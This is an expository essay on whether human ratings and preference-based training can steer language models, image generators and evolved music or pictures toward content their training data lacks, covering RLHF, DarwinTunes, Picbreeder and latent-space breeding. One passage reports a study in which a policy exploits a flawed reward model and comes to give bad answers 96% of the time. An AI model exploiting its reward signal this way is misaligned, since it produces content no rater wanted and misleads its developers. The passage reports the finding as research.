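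*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of rewarding language models for producing a particular movie quote. When only the full quote earned a reward, success depended on how often a model produced the quote before this training. A model that produced it 3.5% of the time ended at 99.9%. One that began at 0.5% reached 10%, another that began at 0.3% reached 0.7%, and one that had never produced it in 10,000 samples still never did. The researchers then gave partial credit based on how few edits would turn an answer into the quote. With partial credit, the model that had begun at 0.5% reached nearly 50%.

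The effect was larger on a competition mathematics problem. A model's success rate rose from 3.9% to 10.2% when only the correct final answer earned a reward. When a second language model gave credit for each of five parts of the solution, the success rate rose to 92.2%. Some successful solutions combined partial steps differently from the reference solution.

Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour that the base model has almost no chance of producing. Their results do not fully support this, because both successes started from behaviour that already appeared in 0.5% to 4% of attempts. In another test, they first trained the mathematics model to avoid the correct solution, which then never appeared in 128 attempts. Partial credit then raised the model's score on the intermediate steps but never led to a correct answer. The graders who gave the rewards also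 knew the quote or the solution in advance, whereas ordinary raters may not know what the next step should look like.

Training must also keep the progress from earlier rounds. In the puzzle experiments, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues spent the same total budget either on one continuous run or on several runs that each restarted from the base model. With one run, 9 of 10 trials learned to switch. With two, four and eight runs, the number fell to 7, 5 and 3, because each restart lost the small gains from the previous run.

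### How much information a choice carries

Raters also face a limit that has nothing to do with the model, because a choice can convey only so much information. If a person picks k of the m outputs on a screen, the number of possible selections is "m choose k", and the choice carries at most

log₂ (m choose k) bits.

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. Picking one of Dawkins's fourteen offspring carries up to 3.8 bits, and picking three faces from a screen of 20 (1,140 possible selections) carries up to 10.2. A choice reaches the maximum only if every selection was equally likely beforehand, so a predictable rater conveys less. If several people judge the same screen and the developer keeps only their pooled verdict, the limit applies to the pooled verdict.

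Singling out a one-in-a-million output takes about 20 bits (log₂ of 1,000,000). In principle, 20 comparisons or two screens of faces could provide them, but only if each choice at least halved the remaining possibilities, and outputs drawn at random rarely divide them that evenly. Rejecting one wrong code for the safe rules out one possibility in 10,000 and provides only about 0.00014 bits, which is why guessing whole codes takes so long.

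A person who had to supply one bit for each of the 9,216 numbers that encode Abdal and colleagues' cat would need about 900 screens, at 10.2 bits per screen.

The number of ratings limits how precisely raters can direct a model, but not how elaborate its output can be. One click can select a detailed face because the generator supplies the detail. In RLHF, 1,000 comparisons carry at most 1,000 bits about what raters want, but if they show that raters prefer shorter answers, the model may shorten its answers to every question.

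### Does zero stay zero?

Because of the multiplication by zero, ratings can't make an idealised model produce anything its base model cannot, so raters can only rearrange what the model learned from its data. This argument relies on premises that often fail for real networks.

It assumes that the missing output has a probability of exactly zero, which is rarely true of a language model. At a β below about 0.0087, the ideal formula would make even the 50-step argument common, although no one will ever sample the whole argument from the base model.

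For this reason, some researchers no longer define support as any probability above zero. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) counts an answer as supported only if its probability is non-trivial. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls behaviour unsupported relative to a given base model, budget and training process, so a better process might reach it. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) points out that tests based on many attempts are only a proxy for support. For example, Bhatnagar (2026) reports in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* that an image generator failed on 20 prompts with 128 tries each but solved half of them with 1,024.

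The premise holds for some fixed image generators. For example, selecting among the outputs of Kamb and Ganguli's idealised generator will never produce a white image with a single black pixel.

A second assumption is that training adjusts each answer separately. The exponential tilt does so by definition, but a network's answers all depend on the same weights. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning computes each update from a batch of recent answers, and an update that makes those answers more probable also changes the probabilities of answers outside the batch. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues observed this in a run where the model never tried the hammer on one of nine types of obstacle during training. Its probability of switching to the hammer on that type still rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned on the other types to try the other tool after repeated failure. In nearly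 every run, the model learned to switch on all nine types or on none.

These were small models in a world where every obstacle follows the same pattern. Their main training recipe had no KL penalty, so the formula didn't limit how far training could move them. When the researchers added a strong penalty, learning still depended on successes, but it took about one and a half times as many. The experiment shows that an output can become common without anyone having sampled or rated it. It doesn't show that a model can learn an output whose initial probability is exactly zero, because the hammer had a small positive probability from the start.

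Even a probability of exactly zero can change if it comes from a setting that excludes unlikely word fragments. If a chatbot chooses only among the 50 most likely fragments, training that favours related fragments could move the fragment ranked 60th into the top 50.

Finally, the argument covers only ratings of the model's own outputs. Developers usually combine these with written examples, which can contain anything. The model had never produced the movie quote in 10,000 samples. After Clay and colleagues trained it on texts that included the quote, it did so 43% of the time, and rewards then raised this to 100%. Raters who are allowed to rewrite answers as well as score them can bypass the limit in the same way.

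The idealised result is therefore not a strict limit on what ratings can do to a real network. The more practical obstacle is that raters will hardly ever see a very rare output, and so will hardly ever reward it, if no likelier steps lead to it and the model has nothing similar to learn from.

### Three conditions for reaching new content

Raters can bring a model to content that its training data lacked only if three conditions hold.

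The model must produce the content, or a step toward it, often enough for it to appear among the outputs that people or the reward model score. If a round contains N outputs and the step has probability p, Np should be well above 1, and the same must hold for each later step. If the model answers in rhyming couplets once in a thousand attempts, about 100 such answers will appear in 100,000 samples, which is probably enough for training. An answer it gives once in a million attempts will usually not appear in that many samples.

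The raters must also recognise the content or the step, so that on average they reward it more than the alternatives. The effect depends heavily on the size of this difference. If raters always approve the target and never approve anything else, the ideal result at β = 0.05 multiplies the target's odds by 485 million. If they approve it 60% of the time and everything else 50% of the time, the average rewards differ by only 0.1, and the factor is e², or about 7.4. Raters who do not know the code of the safe give right and wrong digits the same average reward, however often the right digits appear.

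When a reward model stands in for the raters, it too has to recognise the content, and it is least reliable on rare outputs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which the base model seldom gives bad answers but the reward model wrongly prefers them. Suppose that one answer in a thousand is bad and scores one point too high. A check of 500 ordinary answers will probably contain no bad ones, so the reward model looks sound, but a model trained to the optimum at β = 0.1 gives bad answers 96% of the time. The model moves toward content that no rater wanted. In experiments on clinical notes, correcting an AI judge with expert labels on the base model's ordinary outputs did not solve the problem, but labelling outputs that the trained model was more likely to produce helped.

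The model must then produce the content when later users make normal requests, without the raters' help. Interactive evolution and best-of-n usually fail this condition because they leave the model unchanged. RLHF can meet it, but how far a learned behavior spreads depends on the training prompts and on what the tasks have in common. The switch to the hammer spread to an obstacle where the model had never tried it. By contrast, when Clay and colleagues gave a language model random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%. Its scores for general knowledge and for following instructions dropped by only two or three points. With 10,000 prompts on mixed subjects, random rewards severely lowered all three scores.

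## Pictures and music evolved by public choice without training data

In a few systems, such as DarwinTunes for music and Picbreeder for pictures, crowds of people have bred works from random starting material, with no training data. Anything recognisable in the results had to come from the raters' choices, from chance, or from the encoding (the hand-written rules that turn numbers into a tune or a picture). This makes these systems easier to interpret than RLHF, where the base model has already learned from examples.

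### Music bred by listeners

In *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) investigated how far listeners' preferences alone could shape music. Their program, DarwinTunes, kept a population of 100 eight-second loops of sound. Each loop's genome was a string of numbers, which, according to the computing magazine cs4fn, encoded a small program that determined the instruments and where the notes fell. The population descended from two random loops, and New Atlas reports that it bred at random for 100 generations before anyone rated it.

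Visitors to a website then scored the loops on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". Once they had scored a batch of 20, the program paired up the ten best, mixed the genomes of each pair and added random mutations to make 20 new loops, which replaced the old batch. Over 2,513 such generations, the program made 50,480 loops and 6,931 listeners gave 85,533 ratings, so the average loop received fewer than two. Such noisy selection can still work because a small bias towards better loops adds up over many generations.

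In Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012), researchers drew 2,000 loops at random from the music's whole history and asked listeners to rate them without knowing which generation they came from. The listeners consistently preferred the more evolved loops. The loops' appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off, as did the clarity of their chords and the complexity of their rhythms, which the researchers measured with software.

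A plateau like this might mean that the loops had become as good as they could get, or that listeners had stopped telling them apart. To find out, MacCallum and colleagues used the Price equation, which splits the change in any average trait from one generation to the next into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here z is a loop's value for the trait, such as chord clarity, w is its number of offspring, Δz is its offspring's value minus its own, and a bar marks an average. The first term is the effect of selection, and is positive if loops with more of the trait have more offspring. The second is negative if offspring tend to have less of the trait than their parents. If the loops that listeners choose are 0.3 points better than average, but their offspring are 0.3 points worse than their parents, the two effects cancel and the average stays the same.

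The second term explained most of the plateau. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* gives two likely reasons. Mixing two genomes may have separated genes that worked well together, and mutation may easily damage the structures that make music pleasant. The loops had not reached the peak of appeal that the researchers estimated from chords and rhythm, so the raters could have made the music more appealing if the program had preserved more of what they chose.

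The evolved loops sounded rather like electronic dance music. Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, thought this might reflect who visits such a website: "I wouldn't be surprised if it's a whole lot of little ravers". Nobody tested this guess by running the experiment with a different rater pool. A piece in The Conversation points out that the raters and the chord-detection software both leaned towards Western pop, and suggests trying listeners from other cultures. Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012) objected in a letter to the journal that the study gives selection too much credit, because DarwinTunes altered tunes at random, whereas real musicians alter them on purpose.

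The objection concerns how music develops in the world. It doesn't affect the main result, which is that listeners can move random sound a long way towards music. But these listeners had heard songs all their lives, and they preferred loops with familiar qualities. The program had no training data, so knowledge of existing music could enter it only through its programmers and raters.

### Pictures bred by branching

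Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007, let anyone breed pictures and continue from pictures that others had bred. A small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) draws each picture. For each pixel, the network receives the horizontal position x, the vertical position y and the distance from the centre, and returns the brightness and colour (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, *Picbreeder*, 2011).

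The network consists of simple functions, such as sines and bell curves, joined by weighted connections. If the brightness is e^(−x²), with x = 0 in the middle, the picture shows a bright vertical band that fades equally on both sides, because x and −x give the same value. If another function takes only this value, its output is symmetrical too. Sines make patterns repeat. A network can therefore draw two matching eyes without storing each separately.

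A user who started from scratch saw 15 simple patterns, each generated by a network with a few connections. The user picked one or more, and the program changed the weights at random, sometimes adding a new function or connection. The range of possible pictures could therefore grow during breeding, whereas Dawkins had to program new genes into his biomorphs by hand.

When satisfied, the user published the picture, and anyone could branch from it, using it as the parent of a new line. One person usually tires after 10 to 20 generations, but branching let users build on each other's work. By August 2010, users had published over 7,500 pictures after making more than 155,000 selections. An average picture had about 20 generations in its own session, but 151 when Secretan and colleagues included the generations of all its ancestors. Only 2% of the 763 top-rated pictures had taken 20 generations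 or fewer.

Many of the pictures were recognizable. Users bred faces, butterflies, dolphins, apples, planets, a car and a skull, and their most frequent labels included "Face", "Eye", "Alien", "Fish" and "Bird". The users were not representative of the public. Just over 500 people had registered, and the ten who published most were responsible for over half of the top-rated pictures. The researchers had made 827 of the pictures themselves.

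Picbreeder's users didn't have to agree, because they could take the same picture in different directions. An earlier website, the Living Image Project, used similar networks but had everyone vote on one shared population, which advanced a generation only after 300 votes. In 14 months it collected 8,346 votes and completed 25 generations. Secretan and colleagues add that voters could not coordinate on a recognisable form. DarwinTunes also pooled its ratings, yet it made steady progress at first. It needed only about 34 ratings per generation, and listeners probably agree more about which sounds are unpleasant than voters do about what a vague shape should become.

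### Aiming at a picture that already exists

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six pictures from Picbreeder and tried to breed them again on purpose. They used the same kind of network and the same mutation software, but replaced the human users with a program that scored each candidate by its resemblance to the target, comparing the brightness of every pixel and the changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. They made 20 runs for each target, with 150 pictures per generation instead of 15 and up to 30,000 generations per run.

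| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Users bred the Skull in 74 generations of 15 pictures, or about 1,100 pictures in all. Each of the program's failed attempts to breed it again went through 4.5 million. The network could clearly draw a skull and mutations could lead to one, so the failure must lie in how the program chose pictures.

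The Skull's ancestors included pictures resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users kept these pictures because they liked them, but a program looking for a skull would have had no reason to keep them. Woolley and Stanley call such pictures stepping stones. They argue that a better measure of resemblance would make the problem worse, because it would more reliably reject stepping stones that look nothing like the target. The early ancestors of the Eye did not look like an eye either. In the one run that reproduced the Eye, the intermediate pictures did resemble it, and the program spent thousands of generations correcting small differences.

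Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call the general problem deception, meaning that rewarding progress towards a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. For example, if a maze's exit lies just behind a wall, a robot rewarded for getting closer to the exit will go to the wall and stay there, because the way out first leads away from the exit. In their experiments, a search that rewarded only new behaviour solved such mazes more often and more quickly than one that rewarded closeness to the exit.

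Picbreeder's success may also be less impressive than it looks, because its users had no fixed target. Nobody had asked for a skull; people noticed one after it appeared, and they would have been just as pleased with an owl or a teapot. Suppose a session could produce any of 1,000 recognisable objects, each with an independent chance of one in 1,000. About 63% of sessions would then produce at least one of them, but a user who wanted a particular object would need about 1,000 sessions on average. Comparing Picbreeder's users with a program that must find one given picture is therefore a little unfair to the program.

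Woolley and Stanley partly accept this. They write that the real result is that Picbreeder keeps producing interesting pictures, and that it has shown no tendency to produce the Skull again. The two explanations are compatible, and both suggest that an undirected rater pool can reach much new content but cannot reliably reach any particular piece of it.

The experiment also does not show that searching for a fixed target always fails. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to train a network that reproduced the Skull almost perfectly. They first had to rearrange the evolved network into regular layers, because training failed on its original irregular structure. Gradient descent uses the error at every pixel to calculate how to change every weight. The search that made a face generator draw a cat had a similar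 advantage that people choosing among 15 pictures don't have.

### Raters who want something specific

People who came to Picbreeder with a particular picture in mind were often frustrated. Woolley and Stanley say that trying to breed a flower or a butterfly was usually futile, and that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the Skull again from scratch. Newcomers with no fixed plan often found an appealing picture within 10 to 30 generations. These observations lack a controlled comparison, but they fit the results of the automated runs.

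Aiming for a goal hinders raters less when the intermediate steps resemble the goal. This was true of the language model that learned a movie quote from partial credit, since a correct word in the right place stays correct in the finished text. A rater aiming for a skull, however, could not have recognised beforehand that a doughnut was a step towards one. Whether raters can deliberately lead a model to something new therefore depends a good deal on whether they can judge the parts of the result one at a time.

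Raters with a goal could also start from a picture that someone else had already evolved close to that goal, or they could keep the goal broad. DarwinTunes listeners wanted pleasant music and did not care which tune they got, so almost any improvement counted. Similarly, a group that wants "something more frightening" can succeed in far more ways than a group that wants a particular picture. Raters who already know the steps that lead to a goal can reward the early ones even when they look irrelevant, although random mutations may not produce those steps again.

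Letting people choose the direction while a program looks for variety may help. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, a 2012 paper, proposes a system in which users can also decide how the search proceeds, including by handing it over to novelty search. That gives them more to choose from, but they still have to recognise a useful step.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

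How a network came to draw a picture also affects what people can breed from it next. Kumar and colleagues compared the Skull's original network with the one they had trained to copy it. Both networks have the same layered structure and produce pictures that look identical, but their internal workings are very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, so most of the calculation serves both halves of the face. In the trained network, irregular patterns combine into a symmetrical skull only in the last layer.

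The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened and closed the mouth or made the skull wink, and the picture was still recognisably a skull. In the trained network, the changes produced meaningless distortions and usually broke the symmetry. Someone breeding pictures from the evolved network would get mostly other skulls or faces, rather than the damaged copies that would make up most of the trained network's offspring.

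Selection by people may have favoured this orderliness indirectly. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, a 2017 study of Picbreeder, points out that users rarely publish descendants of a picture unless they can change it in interesting ways. Pictures whose networks vary usefully therefore tend to leave more published descendants, even when users judge only how the pictures look. Messy networks can arise without gradient descent. When Woolley and Stanley's program succeeded in breeding the Crescent again, its networks averaged about 20 functions, compared with 7 in the original.

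Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have similar internal disorder, which would make it harder for them to go beyond their training data. This is still a hypothesis, because the main evidence comes from three Picbreeder images, each drawn by a network that can produce only that image.

### How much the encoding contributed

One objection is that the programmers had already built much of the result into the encoding. Picbreeder's functions favour symmetry and repetition, which are common in faces, insects and skulls. With different functions, users might have bred quite different images.

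A comparison by Secretan and colleagues indicates that the encoding gave Picbreeder's pictures their structure, while human choice made them resemble real things. When the researchers gave every pixel a random colour, they got static. When they evolved networks for about as many generations as on Picbreeder but picked the parents at random, they got smooth, structured patterns that resembled nothing familiar. Only the pictures that people had selected showed recognisable objects.

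Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison quantitatively in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*. They rebuilt Picbreeder, replaced its users with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model, and used another model to score how closely each collection of pictures came to depicting 1,824 common objects. The human collection scored 0.089, Gemini's 0.087, and one bred by random choices 0.080. The scores have no natural unit, so the size of the gaps is hard to interpret, but the order is what one would expect if selection matters.

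The AI model was much worse at finding variety. On a measure of how widely the pictures differed, it scored 0.614, barely above random choice (0.612) and well below the human users (0.681). It often published dozens of near-copies of one picture. Giving it 1,000 different personalities, one for each session, raised the score to 0.665, but 10% to 20% of the pictures were then unreadable, noisy patterns. Picbreeder's users evidently contributed partly by wanting different things. For instance, the series of human-selected pictures that led to a car passed through a face, an eye and a frog.

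By a rough count, the users supplied less than 1% of the information needed to draw the Skull pixel by pixel. Selecting one to 14 of the 15 pictures on a screen conveys at most about 15 bits, so the choices over the Skull's 74 generations conveyed at most about 1,100 bits, plus a little for choosing where to branch. Specifying an arbitrary greyscale picture 128 pixels square, with 256 levels of brightness, takes 131,072 bits. The encoding and random mutations supplied the rest. The users could get a skull from so few choices because the network's offspring were already smooth and often symmetrical.

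Encodings also differ in how firmly they limit the raters. A large enough CPPN can approximate any picture, so Picbreeder's functions made some pictures much easier to reach without ruling out the others. DarwinTunes had firmer limits. Its programmers had fixed the tempo, and according to Inside Science every loop had four bars of four beats and used the twelve notes of the Western scale. Listeners could improve the chords and rhythms within those limits, but they could not have bred a slower loop or one with notes between the piano keys unless someone had rewritten the program.

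## Human selection inside a trained image generator

The programmers of DarwinTunes decided by hand what its listeners could breed, but when people breed pictures inside a trained generator, the training data largely determines the range of possible results. A generator trained on shoes turns almost any list of input numbers into a shoe, so users waste little time on static or shapeless patterns, but they have no obvious way to reach anything other than shoes. Since the generator's weights usually stay fixed, most experiments of this kind test what people can find in it and provide little evidence about what ratings could add.

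### Breeding shoes and faces to order

Bontrager and colleagues asked 16 volunteers to try to recreate particular pictures with their system, which breeds lists of 20 numbers. After practising on chairs, each volunteer chose a shoe from pictures that the system had generated, then tried to recreate it from a random start. In the second task, each volunteer tried to breed a likeness of a face from a photograph, either their own or one in the public domain. Each task lasted at least ten rounds.

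On a scale from 1 to 5, the volunteers rated their success at 3.8 for shoes and 2.2 for faces. Many of them recreated the shoe within a few rounds. With faces, they usually matched only a few characteristics of the target.

The shoe came from the system itself, so at least one list of 20 numbers was certain to reproduce it. The face came from outside, so there may have been no list that would reproduce it exactly, whatever the volunteers selected. That probably explains part of the gap, but the two tasks also used different generators, and Bontrager and colleagues point out that people are less fussy about small differences between shoes than between faces. The volunteers might have done badly even with a face that the generator had produced. Giving them some faces from the generator and some from photographs would have helped to separate these explanations.

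Afterwards, the volunteers reviewed all the pictures they had selected, in random order, and picked the best. On average, the best face came 79% of the way through the run and the best shoe 56%. Choosing at random among ten rounds would average 55%, so the shoes had evidently stopped improving early and the volunteers were guessing between near-identical pictures. The faces were still improving late in the run, but most people stopped at the required ten rounds, so nobody knows how much more the faces would have improved.

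More than half of the volunteers collected separate traits, such as hair and outline, from different faces and dropped those faces once a child had inherited both traits. A quarter picked the closest overall likeness. Their task was much easier than trying to breed Picbreeder's skull again, because a person who wants long hair and a narrow face can recognise each trait separately.

The volunteers also needed to supply very little information. Their choices on each screen convey at most 10.2 bits, so ten rounds convey at most about 100 bits. If those are spread evenly over 20 input numbers, each number gets 5 bits, enough in principle to place it in one of 32 bands. Real choices convey less, because many pictures on a screen resemble each other and the next round is partly random. In a generator with 512 input numbers, 100 bits would be about 0.2 bits per number.

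Letting people edit the latent numbers themselves is one way to get more out of each action. *Interactive Evolution and Exploration Within Latent Level-Design Space of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Schrum, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for designing Super Mario Bros. and The Legend of Zelda levels. Users could breed levels by picking favourites or edit the numbers directly. In a small trial, they slightly preferred editing, but found that using both methods worked better than either alone.

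### Recombining paintings layer by layer

In an ordinary latent space, one number may affect several features at once, so a user who recombines two paintings to get the colours of one and the figure from the other may get neither. *Improving Deep Interactive Evolution with a Style-Based Generator* (2020) addresses this problem with StyleGAN, in which different layers control different aspects of a picture. In a StyleGAN trained on about 82,000 artworks, the early layers mostly set the subject and its forms, the middle ones the composition, and the late ones the colour and texture. The modified system, StyleIE, could recombine two parents in one of these groups of layers and leave the others unchanged.

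Forty students of art, architecture and design used both the ordinary method and StyleIE to approximate Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. They rated their success at 2.7 out of 5 with the ordinary method and 3.75 with StyleIE, and 30 of them preferred StyleIE. Another 20 students were free to breed any expressionist portrait they liked. They gave the ordinary method 3.9 and StyleIE 3.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finer control apparently matters most to people with a specific target, which fits the complaints of Picbreeder users who started with a picture in mind.

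The training set contained 5,844 expressionist works, perhaps including *The Scream*. *Improving Deep Interactive Evolution with a Style-Based Generator* argues that people should be able to reach other styles as long as those styles are in the training data. This is sensible, but it doesn't cover the case where the data lacks what the raters want.

### Drift away from the trained region

Bontrager and colleagues suspect that drifting lists cause the visual flaws in long runs. A short calculation shows that mutation does make the lists drift.

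In training, each of the 20 numbers came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Call the standard deviation of a mutation's noise s. Since each bred list has an even chance of a mutation per round, the average variance of each number after k rounds, ignoring the effect of the user's choices, is

1 + k · s² / 2

With the slider at half strength (s = 0.5), ten rounds raise the variance from 1 to 2.25. The list's length (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) is then about 1.5 times that of a typical random list. Only about one random list in 900 is that long. At full strength the variance reaches 6, and fewer than one random list in a quadrillion is as long, so training almost certainly never used one that long. Users can slow the drift by rejecting damaged pictures, and the two fresh lists in each round bring back ordinary numbers.

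Swapping numbers between parents causes much less trouble. Every number in the child comes from one parent or the other, so if the parents' numbers are typical, the child's usually are too. Averaging two parents errs in the opposite direction, because the average of two unrelated lists is only about 0.71 times as long as a typical one. Bontrager and colleagues suggest blending along the surface of a sphere instead, a method that StyleIE's developers used in their version of the ordinary system. For two lists a and b with an angle θ between them, the child is

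(sin((1 − λ)θ) · a + sin(λθ) · b) / sin θ

where λ runs from 0 (a copy of a) to 1 (a copy of b). Unrelated lists are usually close to perpendicular. Halfway between them, this formula takes 0.71 of each, and since 0.71² + 0.71² is about 1, the child has the usual length. A similar repair works for mutation. If the program multiplies the old numbers by √(1 − s²) before adding the noise, the variance stays at 1 however long the run lasts.

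These repairs keep the pictures clean by confining the search to the region that the generator learned. What the raters lose, if anything, depends on what lies outside that region.

A wandering list can lead to new content only if the pictures keep changing in an orderly way outside the trained region, which they may do for a short distance. If one direction in the latent space turns a head, going a little beyond the usual range may turn it slightly further than in any training photograph. The small diffusion models described earlier drew circles somewhat larger than any in their data, then failed at larger sizes. The raters must also be able to build on what they find. An automatic search of a face generator found cats far outside the generator's usual region, and blends between two of them were incoherent. People who reached such a cat would therefore have had trouble breeding a second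 one from it.

Hagg, Berns and colleagues (2021), in *Expressivity of Parameterized and Data-driven Representations in Quality Diversity Search*, compared a learned encoding of shapes with a hand-built one. The hand-built encoding used 16 numbers to place eight points and joined them into a smooth outline. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into a few numbers and rebuilds them, on random shapes from this encoding. An evolutionary program then searched both encodings for shapes that were symmetrical and as different from one another as possible, making 32 new shapes in each of 1,024 rounds. Searching the hand-built encoding produced the more varied collection. Hagg and colleagues conclude that learned models are better at filling the gaps between known examples than at going beyond them, and recommend searching a hand-built encoding whenever one exists.

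The experiment had no human raters, and its small network drew only black-and-white outlines, so a large modern generator might do better. But the result suggests that even a persistent search of a learned latent space would not find many unfamiliar pictures.

Damage is also partly a matter of taste. Hagg and colleagues mention that artists who use GANs often push them away from their training data on purpose. An artist may like a smeared face and breed a series of them. A smear is new in the weak sense that no training photograph contains it, but it is little use to someone who wants the generator to draw a particular thing that its data lacked. The flaws in long runs look much more like smears than new objects. Nobody seems to have measured how often drift produces something people recognise as a different kind of thing.

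### Hybrid animals and local fashions

The website Meet the Ganimals, which Epstein and colleagues described in 2020, gives the public a much larger supply of pictures with content absent from the training data. It uses BigGAN, a generator trained on photographs with 1,000 category labels. Each label has its own set of input numbers, and the website creates hybrids by mixing the numbers for different animals. Billions of hybrids are possible, including a cross between a hammerhead shark and a macaw. Presumably, no training photograph shows such an animal.

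The mixing produces these creatures without help from raters, who affect which ones people see. Of the two-animal hybrids the site offered users, 30% came from recipes the designers liked, 60% from two kinds of random draw, and 10% from the hybrids that earlier users had rated the cutest, creepiest, most realistic or most memorable. Users could then breed their favourites into four-way hybrids. In the first month, 4,392 people generated 51,110 animals and bred 10,587.

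In *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) used the website to test whether separate groups of voters would come to favour different animals. They randomly assigned 549 voters to 16 separate worlds, each starting with the same 47 animals. People could vote for animals they liked, and their votes affected only their own world. In eight worlds, voters saw each animal's vote total, and popular animals appeared larger. In the other eight, they did not see the totals. Half of each group saw the animals in a scrolling list, and the other half saw them all at once in a cloud. Every voter could choose from up to 60 animals, half of them past favourites and half recent discoveries.

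Other users recorded whether the animals had features such as eyes, a head, legs and fur. Most worlds came to favour animals that resembled ordinary pets, with eyes, a nose and a head, and did not live underwater. Several worlds, in all of which voters could see earlier votes, instead favoured underwater creatures without eyes, noses or heads. A few early votes for an odd creature can make it more prominent, which attracts more votes. By chance, a different creature may receive those early votes in the next world.

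The result is striking, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. Each combination of layout and visible votes had only four worlds, with about 34 voters and 148 votes per world. Epstein and colleagues had planned for 1,000 participants but stopped early, before looking at the results, because too few people came. They measured in three ways how far apart the worlds ended up. With the ten traits condensed to two dimensions, worlds with visible votes were significantly farther apart (p = 0.030, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if visible votes made no difference). With all ten traits, the difference was just short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.053). A measure that also compared the spread of traits within each world showed no significant difference (p = 0.607).

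All three measures were significant among the worlds with the list layout, with p-values between 0.013 and 0.021. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people rely more on others' votes when they have to scroll. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from eight worlds. The tests also compared pairs of worlds, and each world belonged to three pairs, so the p-values may make the evidence look stronger than it is.

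Even if the effect is real, the voters mostly made eyeless underwater creatures locally popular. Such creatures were available from the start, because BigGAN's training categories include jellyfish and sea anemones. The result is encouraging for a rater pool that wants to make rare content common, and it suggests that the outcome can depend on a few early votes as well as on what most people like. It doesn't show that voting can produce an animal outside the range of BigGAN's mixtures.

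### Judges who took no part in the breeding

Most of these studies relied on the breeders' own opinion of their results. Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, also asked outsiders. They trained a generator on 81,444 artworks in 27 styles to produce pictures that pass as art but are hard to assign to any one style. The training had therefore pushed the pictures away from established styles before anyone rated them.

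Five people then scored 15 pictures per round from 1 to 10, for 25 rounds, and pictures with higher average scores had more offspring. The five often disagreed. One picture's scores spanned the whole scale, and only one picture got the same score, an 8, from everyone. But their average scores rose steadily and were still rising at the end. In a parallel run from the same starting pictures, a program trained on people's ratings of photographs did the scoring. Its scores rose too, but the resulting pictures were rather blurry.

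Hall and Yaman next showed 31 new judges pairs of pictures, one evolved and one random picture from the generator. The judges preferred the evolved picture in 60% of cases when the five raters had bred it, and in 49%, no better than chance, when the program had. So the raters had found something that other people also liked, while the program had mostly produced pictures that met its own criteria.

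The 60% probably overstates what breeding achieved. The evolved pictures were the ten best from the whole run, so some of their advantage may come from best-of-n selection among 375 pictures. Comparing them with the ten best of 375 random pictures would have been fairer. The reported significance (p < 0.001) also treats all 310 judgments as independent, although they concerned only ten pairs of pictures. The evolved picture came out ahead in eight of the ten pairs, and ten coin tosses would give eight or more heads about one time in 18.

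The breeding may not have improved the pictures much. When two pictures became too similar, the system replaced one with a new random picture that the scoring program had touched up. Of the 17 newcomers, 14 scored above the average for their round. Hall and Yaman suggest that the raters enjoyed novelty. But if 25 rounds of selection had made the population much better than random pictures, newcomers should have scored below average, since the program's touch-ups made no difference to human judges in a separate test. Either the raters strongly favored novelty, or the evolved pictures were not much better than random ones. A preference for novelty would help a rater pool move away from familiar pictures, at least until the new ones became familiar.

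### Diffusion models

*Diffusion Crossover* (Kumada, Hiwa and Hiroyasu, 2026) breeds pictures from a diffusion model by letting children inherit the random noise used to make their parents. This includes the starting noise and the fresh noise that the model adds at each of 1,000 steps. For the early steps, which set the overall shape, the program blends two parents' noise along a sphere with the formula given above. For the remaining steps, it draws new noise, which acts as mutation. Blending for more steps makes the children more like their parents and less like one another.

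The system shows ten pictures and the user picks two. Kumada and colleagues trained one model on handwritten 5s and another on pictures of sofas, then acted as the users. They aimed for a thick, bold 5, and by the sixth round the screen was full of them. A cushioned L-shaped sofa took seven rounds, although the cushions appeared less reliably than the overall shape. Sometimes an L-shaped parent produced children that were U-shaped or had the L reversed.

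Picking two pictures from ten conveys at most 5.5 bits of information, so the five choices that led to the sixth round conveyed at most 27. Those choices steered about a million random numbers per digit, which works only because most of the numbers have little effect on what the user is selecting for, such as a thicker 5. Both targets were ordinary members of their class. The experiment shows that people can recombine pictures inside a diffusion model, but the authors were the only users, and they had no reason to look for anything absent from the training data.

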